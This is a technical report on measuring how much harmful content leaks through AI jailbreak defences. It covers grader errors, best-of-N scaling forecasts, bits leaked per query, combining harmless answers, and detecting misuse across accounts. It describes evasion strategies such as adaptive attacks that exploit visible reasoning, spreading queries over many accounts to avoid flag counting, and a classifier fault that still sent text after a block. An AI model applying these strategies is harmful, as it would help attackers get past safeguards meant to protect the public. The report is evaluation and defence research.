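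When the true rate of harmful answers is 10%, false positives and false negatives almost cancel out. The graders make a defence look worse than it is when the true rate is below about 9%, and better than it is when the rate is higher. If these error rates apply, an observed rate of 1% can't be distinguished from zero, because false positives alone would produce a rate of 2.3%.

The last row matters when searching for universal jailbreaks because FAR.AI sets the threshold for one at 75%. An attack that actually drew harmful answers to 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, so it would usually miss the threshold. Timm and colleagues accept that their testing may have found more jailbreaks than the graders identified. The undercount may be smaller than this example suggests, because the strongest attacks may produce fuller answers that the graders seldom miss.

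The correction also has a margin of error. A false-positive rate based on about eight mistakes has a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 4.4%. Across that interval, an observed rate of 10% could correct to anywhere from 7.8% to 11.8%, even if the false-negative rate is exactly right.

### Why the error rates may not carry over

Timm and colleagues drew 400 of the 600 answers from two models that attacks often succeeded against, with equal numbers that the graders had counted as jailbroken and not jailbroken. The other 200 were a random sample from two models that seldom gave harmful answers. Balancing a sample by the graders' verdicts makes it more informative, but it can badly distort the error rates.

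Suppose a grader checks 1,000 answers and flags 100 of them.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 855 |

The grader missed 45 of 135 harmful answers, so its false-negative rate is 33%. It wrongly flagged 10 of 865 harmless answers, so its false-positive rate is 1.2%. Suppose a tester checks all 100 flagged answers and a random 100 of the 900 unflagged ones, about five of which would be harmful. In this sample, the grader would appear to have missed about 5 of 95 harmful answers (5.3%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 105 harmless ones (9.5%).

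With these figures, the formula turns the observed 10% into 0.6%, although the true rate is 13.5%. Weighting each group by its size corrects this. In the sample, 90% of flagged answers and 5% of unflagged answers are harmful, so the estimate for the full set is 0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 900, or 135 harmful answers out of 1,000.

FAR.AI calculated its published rates from raw counts in the sample. In a test of a strong defence, the graders flag far fewer than half of the answers, so the false-positive rate is probably below 2.3% and the false-negative rate may be above 23.6%. The same graders flagged no answers in the baseline test on the Propensity requests, which supports the lower false-positive rate. A 1% leakage rate from a model that mostly refuses could therefore be real, even though the correction gives zero.

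Error rates also vary by subject. The false-positive rate was 7.6% for chemical weapons and below 3% in every other subject. The graders missed 33% of harmful answers in biology but 11.4% in cyberattacks. A model that leaked equally in both would therefore look safer in biology.

When a defence lets little through, the tester can avoid most of these problems by having people read every flagged answer, which removes the false positives. This takes very little time if the graders flag 10 answers in 1,000. People still need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many harmful ones the graders missed.

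### How far graders agree with people

Four studies from 2026 compare automated graders on the same answers.

| Study | Answers | Human labels | Best agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 from two small open models under suffix attacks | One researcher | A yes-or-no model with written criteria, kappa 0.81 |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter* | 330 from GPT-4o mini, with no refusals | The researchers' own rule | JailMeter, 97.3% correct |
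| Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | The same 330, and 400 from four older models | Taken from earlier studies | JADES, 95.2% and 92.3% correct |
| Liu and colleagues | 4,000 from four older models under five attacks | Five graduate students, by majority vote | Their own grader, FJAR, average success rate 9.7% against 11.1% |

The best graders break the judgement into smaller steps. JailMeter divides an answer into short pieces and keeps those related to the original request. Two models assess whether the selection is relevant and concise, and it is revised until it stops improving. A final model then judges what is left. This filtering addresses the long answers that Anthropic's rubric misgraded. The full procedure was right on 97.3% of the answers, compared with 87.9% for the final model alone.

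JADES splits the request into smaller questions, weights each one and scores how well the answer addresses it. The weights can keep a minor detail from counting as much as an important one, so that in a bread recipe, for example, the salt counts for less than the rising time.

FJAR gives the grader a list of what a full answer should cover and sorts answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. The average attack success rate it measured was 18.5% without the list and 9.7% with it, compared with 11.1% for human graders. But Liu and colleagues report only overall rates for each attack, and two graders can give the same rate while disagreeing about which answers are harmful. Measuring leakage request by request requires knowing how often FJAR and human graders agree on individual answers.

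Accuracy alone can make a useless grader look good. Only 73 of Huang and colleagues' 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a grader that labelled every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. A grader based on Llama Guard had exactly this accuracy and found none of the 73. Another, JailbreakRadar, found 72 of them but flagged about 305 answers, which would put the success rate at 92% instead of 22%. Testers should publish the rates of missed jailbreaks and false alarms alongside accuracy.

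The same grader can perform very differently from one test to another. Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini as the grading model, and it found about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of successes found with the share of flagged answers that were flagged correctly, was 37.5%. Mu ran StrongREJECT on the same data with a grading model that had no safety training, and its F1 score was 85.0%. Other settings also differed, so the grading model may not explain the whole gap. JailMeter did worse in Mu's test than in its own paper, since no grader in Mu's test exceeded 95.2% on those answers.

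Both results need some caution. Mu's comes from a single-author preprint. The two sets of human labels come from the groups that designed JailMeter and JADES, so a grader may agree with the labels partly because both reflect the same group's idea of a successful jailbreak.

Huang and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is complete, so half a recipe counts as a failure. Mu took 400 answers from the JADES study, which has a middle category for partial success, and counted the partial successes as successes. This difference matters for measuring leakage because a grader that agrees almost perfectly with Huang and colleagues' labels could still miss most partial answers.

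### When the grader changes which model looks safer

Wan and colleagues used eight graders to compare small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the same suffix attack. The human grader found little difference between the models.

| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama 3 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama 2 |

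The classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful answers from Llama 3, and 14 of those were misinformation such as fake news. The moderation filter, which receives only the answer and not the request, flagged 32 Llama 3 answers that were apparently refusals, mostly because they mentioned weapons such as bombs. Only the moderation filter's gap remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and it came mainly from the filter's mistakes.

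The other six graders put the two models within a percentage point of each other. This is some reassurance, but the graders agreed least about harmful answers, which matter most for leakage. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, nearly all of them harmless. The 112 disputed answers included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled harmful.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer reversal. Under the attack that uses code and ciphers, people counted 19 successes in 200 on Llama 2 and four on Vicuna. Refusal matching gave 176 on Llama 2 and 188 on Vicuna, which made Vicuna look less safe. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models cannot do the decoding this attack requires, so they may agree to help but produce nothing relevant.

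The cut-off can matter as much as the grader. In Wan and colleagues' study, one grading model rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human grader's, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. A second model used a scale from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off because most of its scores were near 0 or 10.

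Graders sometimes disagree because they measure different things. One may judge whether the model did what the request asked, while another judges whether the answer could cause harm. In one case, a model was asked for fake news and wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two graders flagged it for violence and two treated it as an obvious joke. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are measuring, choose a grader that fits it and check whether their conclusions hold under a second grader.

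### Whether the answers are correct

An answer can be detailed and relevant but still wrong. Timm and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were accurate, or how much they would add to what an attacker could do without the model. A rubric catches some errors because invented details will not match it, but the rubric's own details come from another model and may also be wrong.

Jailbreaks can make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, an open model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak can only change the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to lower that quality. The researchers then applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o, and again the ones that best prevented refusals tended to reduce the number of correct answers.

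Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. According to Huang and colleagues, Nikolić's team trained models to refuse questions in subjects where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and biology, and then tested whether jailbreaks could recover correct answers. This measures the loss objectively without using dangerous material. Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not resemble real harmful requests, which often call for a long procedure instead of one correct answer.

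The loss may be disappearing as models become more capable. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that it is, and they argue that developers cannot rely on the loss for safety. This is plausible, because a stronger model can decode a disguised request and still answer it well. The results for Dolphin and GPT-4o are from 2024, so they don't justify discounting leakage from current models.

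Wrong answers may also be a smaller problem than vague ones. When Liu and colleagues sorted the failed attacks, they found few incorrect answers and far more unhelpful ones, which touched on the subject without enough detail to act on. However, FJAR checked correctness against reference lists made with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it could have missed errors that an expert would notice.

A tester can use harmless questions with known answers to measure how much an attack reduces the chatbot's accuracy. In the bakery, the tester could apply the attack to questions about a white loaf whose recipe is public. If the chatbot gets 90% right when asked plainly and 60% under the attack, the attack has reduced its correct answers by a third. The loss might be different for the secret recipe, but the test would show whether the attack damages answers on a closely related subject.

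### Reporting the spread of scores

A single success rate does not measure how much detail the successful answers gave or how close the others came to succeeding. Suppose a tester tries the same ten requests against defences C and D, and records each defence's fullest answer to each request as a share of the helpful-only average.

| Detail in the fullest answer | Defence C | Defence D |
|---|---|---|
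| None | 7 requests | 0 requests |
| Some, but less than half | 0 | 7 |
| At least half, but not full | 3 | 0 |
| Full | 0 | 3 |

C and D both have a success rate of 30% at the half-detail standard. But an attacker gets only three partial answers under C, and gets three full answers plus a partial answer to every other request under D. Publishing the number of requests in each band lets readers apply the standard that suits the attacker they have in mind.

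The amount of detail is only half of what makes an answer dangerous. A full answer to a minor request may do less damage than half an answer to a serious one. If experts have rated the severity of each request before the test, the tester can split the table by severity:

| Severity of the request | None | Less than half | At least half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Serious | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

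In this example, three of the ten requests get answers with at least half of the detail, and two of those requests are minor. The third is serious and is the most worrying result, so an expert should read that answer first and judge whether it is correct and whether it adds anything to what a textbook would give.

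## How leakage grows with the number of queries

A table of graded answers shows what an attacker gets for a fixed number of queries. Real attackers choose how many queries to send, and they get more harmful output as they send more. They can retry one request until it succeeds, use each reply to improve the next attempt, or combine harmless answers into a forbidden one.

### Retrying one request

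Suppose each try at a request has a chance p of producing a harmful answer, whatever happened on earlier tries. One try fails with chance 1 − p, so n tries all fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a success probability p of 0.1%, the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 50% after about 693 tries and 95% after about 3,000.

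| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a defence cuts the chance that each query succeeds to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many queries to get the same result. That may be enough to make someone typing by hand give up, but someone running a program against a service with no query limits may only have to pay more.

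The formula fails if the tries are not independent. If a filter always blocks a certain text, repeating that text gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts.

Grading errors build up in the same way, so people should read the answers behind any success that took hundreds of tries to find.

### Why an average chance gives the wrong forecast

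Requests differ in how likely a model is to answer them, so putting their average chance into the formula gives the wrong result. Suppose one of a tester's ten requests has a 9.1% chance of being answered on each try and the other nine have a 0.1% chance each, which makes the average 1%.

| Tries per request | Share answered, forecast from the average | Share answered, true expected value |
|---|---|---|
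| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 67% |

In a set of one easy request and nine hard ones, the easy request accounts for most of the average success rate per try, but it counts only once toward the share of requests answered. After 100 tries it has almost certainly been answered, and any further increase in the share depends on the nine hard requests. Calculating the share from the average rate therefore always gives too high a figure, unless every request has the same chance of being answered or there is only one try.

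A tester might instead estimate each request's chance separately and apply the formula to each. The resulting forecast tends to be too low, because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimated chance of zero and is then predicted never to be answered. Its true chance may be 0.5%, and it would then almost certainly be answered within 1,000 tries.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on 159 requests from HarmBench, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two graders, for 12 combinations in all. The forecasts used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests answered within 1,000 tries. The request-by-request method's forecast was too low in 11 combinations and exactly right in the other, where every request was answered. Its average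 error was 12 percentage points.

### Power laws in repeated sampling

The requests with very small chances determine how leakage grows in the long run. Suppose the chances in a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered after n tries is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

About 9% of requests remain unanswered after ten tries and 1% after 100. If every request had a 50% chance of being answered on each try, only 0.1% would remain after ten. The chance that any single request remains unanswered falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average across requests falls much more slowly because a few requests are unlikely to be answered on any given try.

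Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version of this result. If the number of requests with chances near zero follows a power law, then the unanswered share also follows one when n is large, roughly C × n⁻ᵇ for constants C and b. When more requests have tiny chances, b is smaller and the unanswered share falls more slowly.

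They checked this against earlier data from repeated attacks on several leading models, using 159 harmful prompts. Success on each prompt rose as the simple formula predicts, and for most models the average followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average rose faster. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of tries, so this model had no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average.

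Many forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of tries, then extend the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this is often inaccurate. The fitted points all come from the same set of tries, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The success rate may also follow a power law only after more tries than the tester can run. In their tests, the extended lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

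Kazdan et al. and Feng et al. recommend using a beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies across requests. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The tester finds the values of α and β that best fit the number of successful tries on each request. With this method, zero successes in 100 tries counts as evidence of a low chance, without assuming that the chance is zero.

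Feng and colleagues then extend the measured result from n tries to a larger number N:

share answered after N = 1 − (share unanswered after n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 40% of requests remain unanswered after 100 tries and α is 0.3. After 1,000 tries, the unanswered share should be 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 20%. If α is 0.6, it should be 10%. The difference matters more for an attacker who wants answers to 95% of requests, which would take about 102,000 tries in the first case and 3,200 in the second. (Feng and colleagues state at one point that a smaller α means faster growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

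This method missed the true share by 1.7 percentage points on average. Its largest error was six points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were slightly too low, so the forecast is not a reliable upper limit. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised the average error only to 2.1 points, which suggests that moderately small test sets can still give useful forecasts.

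The same study shows that ranking attacks by a single try can be misleading. Adversarial suffixes from a model trained to write them did better than random changes to spelling and capital letters on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, but the random changes overtook them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had worked on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%, according to one of the graders.

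### Where to spend the tries

Testers often try every request the same number of times. Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving the next try to the request with the fewest successes so far, and breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest tries. Once a request has succeeded several times, more tries on it add little, because an attacker who can make many tries will get that answer anyway.

A formula for a simpler forecasting method supports this. To forecast success after k tries, the best number of tests for a request that succeeds with probability p on each try is proportional to √(p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹), which is highest when p is 1/(2k). A tester interested in 1,000 tries should therefore run the most tests on requests that succeed about once in 2,000 tries. Testers don't know in advance which requests these are, but concentrating on those that have not yet succeeded is a reasonable approximation.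 In simulations, this worked at least as well as testing every request equally, and it helped most when a few requests were much harder than the rest.

Both studies share a limitation that matters especially for filters. A beta distribution gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If a filter blocks 30% of requests every time, the true share answered can never exceed 70%. A tester can look for such a ceiling by trying the unanswered requests many more times, but Kazdan and colleagues point out that even their 10,000 samples per request could not measure chances below one in 10,000.

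Their method also assumes that a request's chance stays fixed, which rules out attackers who adapt to the replies.

### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

Besides retries, many queries can come from millions of people who each word a question differently. A test will include few of their wordings. Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast the results of a deployment of that size from a much smaller test.

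For each query in the test, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that exact wording with the behaviour in question. They then forecast three quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among all the queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level |
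| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful answer if each query is sent once |

Aggregate risk can be high even when the worst query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecast relies on a pattern in the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, −log Q(n) often follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −log Q(n) falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Continuing this pattern gives the last two rows.

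| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried it on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

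These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data. This is an advantage for safety, because a developer may release a dangerous model if the forecast is too low.

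But some forecasts were very wrong. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors of this size made little practical difference, and the average error in absolute terms was below two percentage points.

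Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, because that can be read directly from the model's output probabilities. This understates leakage when the model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Three times out of four, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. An answer can contain the keyword and still be useless, so these figures are better evidence of how well the forecasting method works than of how dangerous the models are.

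The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but a popular chatbot's real use is larger than a test by a much greater factor. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, which would quickly become false if a new jailbreak spread online.

### Bits leaked per query

Attackers who adapt can learn from a failed attempt. A refusal may reveal which word triggered it, for example, or the model's visible reasoning may show that it nearly complied. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to measure how much this information reduces the number of queries an attack needs.

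They call whatever the attacker sees after one query Z. This may include the answer, the model's visible reasoning and the probabilities it gave to each word. T is what the attacker wants to find out, which for a jailbreak is whether the attack succeeds. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about T:

I(Z;T) = Σ p(z,t) log₂ [p(z,t) / (p(z)p(t))]

The sum covers every pair of values of Z and T. If Z and T are independent, p(z,t) equals p(z)p(t), so every logarithm is zero and the query leaks nothing. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

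If ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, Kaneko and Baldwin give the number of queries needed as:

N = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

The formula divides the evidence needed for that level of confidence by the evidence each query supplies. Suppose a customer of the bakery wants to know whether the chatbot will discuss a certain ingredient, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each reply contains a hint that is right 60% of the time, which gives her 0.029 bits. For a 1% chance of error she needs log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, so she needs about 229 queries. If the hints are right 80% of the time, each one supplies 0.278 bits and she needs about 24.

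Kaneko and Baldwin's formula is more useful as a scaling rule than as the strict minimum they present. It predicts that an adaptive attacker who gets twice as much information per query needs about half as many queries. It cannot be a strict minimum, because a hint that is always right supplies one bit and settles the question in one query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven. The derivation also treats T as a single fixed fact, while in the jailbreak experiment each reply succeeds or fails separately.

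The experiment supports the rule. It covered GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. All seven faced jailbreaks, and the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 models also faced attempts to recover hidden instructions and to recover text that the researchers had made them forget. The attackers saw the answer, either alone or with word probabilities, visible reasoning or both.

On a graph of log N against log I, the rule predicts a line with a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For attacks that only paraphrased the request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, as expected if the attacker ignores the extra information. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. With this many tests, one such value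 could easily arise by chance.

Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries, while those who also saw word probabilities needed about 100. Visible reasoning reduced the number to a few dozen. Developers can therefore make adaptive attacks take more queries by hiding word probabilities and reasoning, but honest users who rely on this information would lose it too.

For jailbreaks, the leaked bits measure information about whether an attack will succeed, not the amount of harmful content. A refusal that names the forbidden word may leak many bits and contain nothing dangerous. The success label also came from OpenAI's moderation filter, which Wan and colleagues had found to flag refusals because they mentioned weapons. A report on a defence should list bits per query as a measure of how quickly attackers can improve, and list separately how much harmful detail they obtain.

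### Answers that are harmless separately

An attacker can learn a forbidden answer by combining harmless ones, as the bakery customer worked out the amount of water from other weights, even if no single attempt "succeeds" in the usual sense. Glukhov and colleagues define an inferential adversary as someone who wants to become more confident about a forbidden answer and can ask the model a limited number of questions, through whatever filters protect it. The attacker's final beliefs are what matter, so a grader has to judge the replies together.

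Their measure is called impermissible information leakage. If b is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange and a is the confidence afterwards, then:

leakage = a × log(a/b)

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. Multiplying by *a* keeps the score low if the attacker is still unsure. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage |
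|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.98 |
| 25% | 90% | 1.15 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.11 |

Confidence rises ninefold in each of the first two rows, but only the second attacker ends up with an answer worth acting on. The attackers in the last two rows end equally confident, but the expert who began at 80% has learned much less from the model than the person who was guessing among four options.

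Glukhov and colleagues used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a filter had classified as unsafe. Small versions of Mistral and Llama carried out the attacks by questioning Llama-3.1-70B. The table compares combined answers against PAIR, the rewriting attack, and gives the average number of times the filters flagged a message or reply per attack. An attack usually involved six exchanges.

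| Subject and attacking model | Leakage, combined answers | Leakage, PAIR | Flags, combined answers | Flags, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Biology, Llama | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry, Mistral | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Chemistry, Llama | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Combining answers also set off fewer flags in every row. Only the leakage difference for chemistry with Mistral could easily be due to chance. PAIR's task was harder because it required a clear answer to the forbidden question in a single reply, which is what the filters check for.

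### What a guarantee would cost

To rule out this kind of leakage, Glukhov and colleagues also require that no attacker in a stated group can expect to gain more than ε from any set of k queries. This is a worst-case limit, so it must hold even for the most revealing questions anyone could ask.

Checking every possible set of questions is impractical, so the aim is to find a limit on each reply that also limits the total. If each reply leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero if the replies are independent once the secret is known. It would not be zero in the bakery example, where the weight of the flour or the loaf alone reveals little about the water, but the two together reveal a lot. A limit on each reply may therefore be misleading in the cases that matter most.

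Even when the extra term is zero, meeting the guarantee makes the model much less useful. One way to meet it is to return only some of the model's answers and otherwise return nothing. The share of answers returned is ε divided by the most that a single reply could leak, capped at 100%. Suppose a reply could leak 0.5 and the developer wants to keep the total leakage below 1.

| Queries the attacker can send | Leakage allowed per reply | Share of answers returned |
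|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

Usefulness to honest users falls in the same proportion wherever the developer applies the rule. At 1,000 queries, a baker would get a reply to one question in 500. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit, which implies that any defence of this kind reduces usefulness to honest users most when the information they want overlaps with forbidden information. The baker would get less useful answers about dough, but not necessarily about opening hours.

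No developer would run a chatbot on these terms, but the result is useful in practice because it shows the trade-off. A promise to limit leakage means little without a stated number of queries, and that number has to include queries from all the accounts one attacker can use.

### Who decides what is forbidden, and what the attacker already knows

The guarantee assumes that someone has listed the forbidden questions and their answers. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, which have one correct option. It is harder with a real procedure, because it has many possible versions and experts may disagree about which steps are dangerous. If the bakery lists only the amount of water as secret, a defence can stay within its limit while revealing how wet the dough is, which is nearly the same fact.

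The measure also depends on the attacker's starting knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues estimated this from the probabilities that the attacking model gave to each answer option before it asked anything. Language models can be more or less confident than their accuracy justifies, and a small model's knowledge may not resemble a person's. Glukhov and colleagues also left out questions on which the attacking model was already nearly certain, so the averages cover only questions where there was something to learn.

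Part of the measured gain may come from the attacking model's own reasoning, since breaking a problem into smaller questions can help even if the model answers them itself. A tester can check this by running the same exchange with the attacking model answering its own questions, then subtracting that gain from the total. Reporting leakage for several kinds of attacker would also help, such as a novice who considers every option equally likely and a specialist who starts out fairly confident.

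### Detecting misuse across queries

The retry formula also gives the chance that a defender's filters flag an attacker at least once over many questions. When the Llama attacker combined answers about biology, the filters raised an average of only 0.03 flags per attack. At that rate, someone who needed answers to 100 such questions could expect about three flags. If flags occur independently, the chance of at least one is 95%.

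Honest users also accumulate flags. Suppose a filter flags 5% of an attacker's messages and 0.1% of an honest user's, and staff review any account with five flags.

| Who sends the messages | Accounts | Messages per account | Chance that any account reaches five flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest user | 1 | 200 | About 2 in a million |
| An attacker | 1 | 200 | 97% |
| The same attacker | 20 | 10 | 0.1% |

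Counting flags over time lets even a weak filter reliably detect an attacker who uses only one account. Spreading the same 200 messages over 20 accounts defeats this method almost completely. Reviewing every account with a single flag would catch about eight of the 20, but it would also mean reviewing 18% of honest users who send 200 messages. If the provider knew that the 20 accounts belonged to one person, the chance of detection would return to 97%, so linking accounts can matter more than the accuracy of the filter.

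Counting flags does little to stop someone who splits a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. A monitor would have to read an account's questions together and judge what someone could learn from the combined answers, which is harder when the questions come from different accounts.

Testers can measure how well a monitor detects a harmful task split across several questions by hiding those questions among ordinary conversations. They should run the test with all the questions in one account, then again with the questions spread over several accounts. The useful results are the share of tasks detected, how much leaked before detection, and how often the monitor flags honest people who work in the same field. A monitor that detects the task only after the last question has not prevented any leakage, although it may help identify the person responsible.

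### Reporting a curve

A single success rate doesn't show how leakage grows with the number of queries. Suppose that on each try, defence E gives each of 100 requests a 0.5% chance of being answered, while defence F gives ten of them a 50% chance and always blocks the other 90.

| Tries per request | Share answered under E | Share answered under F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |
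| 100 | 39% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |

A test with ten tries per request, such as FAR.AI's baseline, would favour E, while one with 100 would favour F. Both results are correct, but a reader needs the whole curve to see which applies to a particular attacker.

The tester does not need a separate experiment for each point. If a request produced s harmful answers in b tries, the estimated chance of at least one in k tries, for any k up to b, is:

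1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

Here C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from b. With two successes in 100 tries, the estimate for ten tries is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%. Averaging these estimates over the requests gives one point on the curve, and repeating the calculation for other values of k gives the rest.

Beyond b tries, the curve is a forecast, so the tester should draw that part differently and name the forecasting method. The margin of error, and the upper bound when no request has produced an answer, should still depend on the number of requests, not the number of tries.

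The horizontal axis of a plot of leakage against queries should count every query the attacker sends, including those used to search for a working attack. Retries, adaptive attacks and combined answers each need their own curve, because a defence can limit one without limiting the others. For combined answers, the vertical axis can show the average leakage or the share of forbidden questions that the attacker eventually answers correctly. If the provider suspends accounts, the tester should run the attacks with suspensions in force and mark how many accounts the attacker had used at each point.

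## What large tests of deployed safeguards found

The largest published tests of commercial safeguards were designed to find universal jailbreaks, not to measure how leakage varies with the number of queries. Their results still include evidence about how many individual requests got harmful answers, though readers often have to work out the figure themselves.

### Anthropic's first bounty programme

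Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of ten requests about weapons their attack got the model to answer.

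In nine of the 113 reports, the model answered more than six of the ten requests with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model. No report contained answers to all ten at that level of detail, so best-single-attack coverage was between 70% and 90%. A report with at least eight such answers would count as a universal jailbreak under the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use. Any-attack coverage was 100%, because the model answered even the hardest request in four reports. At full detail, best-single-attack coverage was at most 50%.

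The number of successful reports per request shows which requests were easier but not how often an attempt succeeded, because participants chose which attacks to submit. They may have tried the hardest request thousands of times to get those four successes. The 0.5% success rate on the random sample of contest prompts also does not show whether a few requests account for most of the leakage.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the results come from a much stricter system than honest users would accept. A revised version that covered the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the recorded attacks. But the participants had designed those attacks for the prototype and couldn't adapt them to the new version.

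In a later summary, Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, although Sharma and colleagues report none. Anthropic is probably referring to the public challenge of February 2025, which was a separate test.

### Text that reaches the attacker despite a block

One report in the bounty programme looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the deployment. After the output classifier flagged an answer, the system still sent up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words. They did not count the report as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifier, but a measure of leakage should include the text because the attacker still received it.

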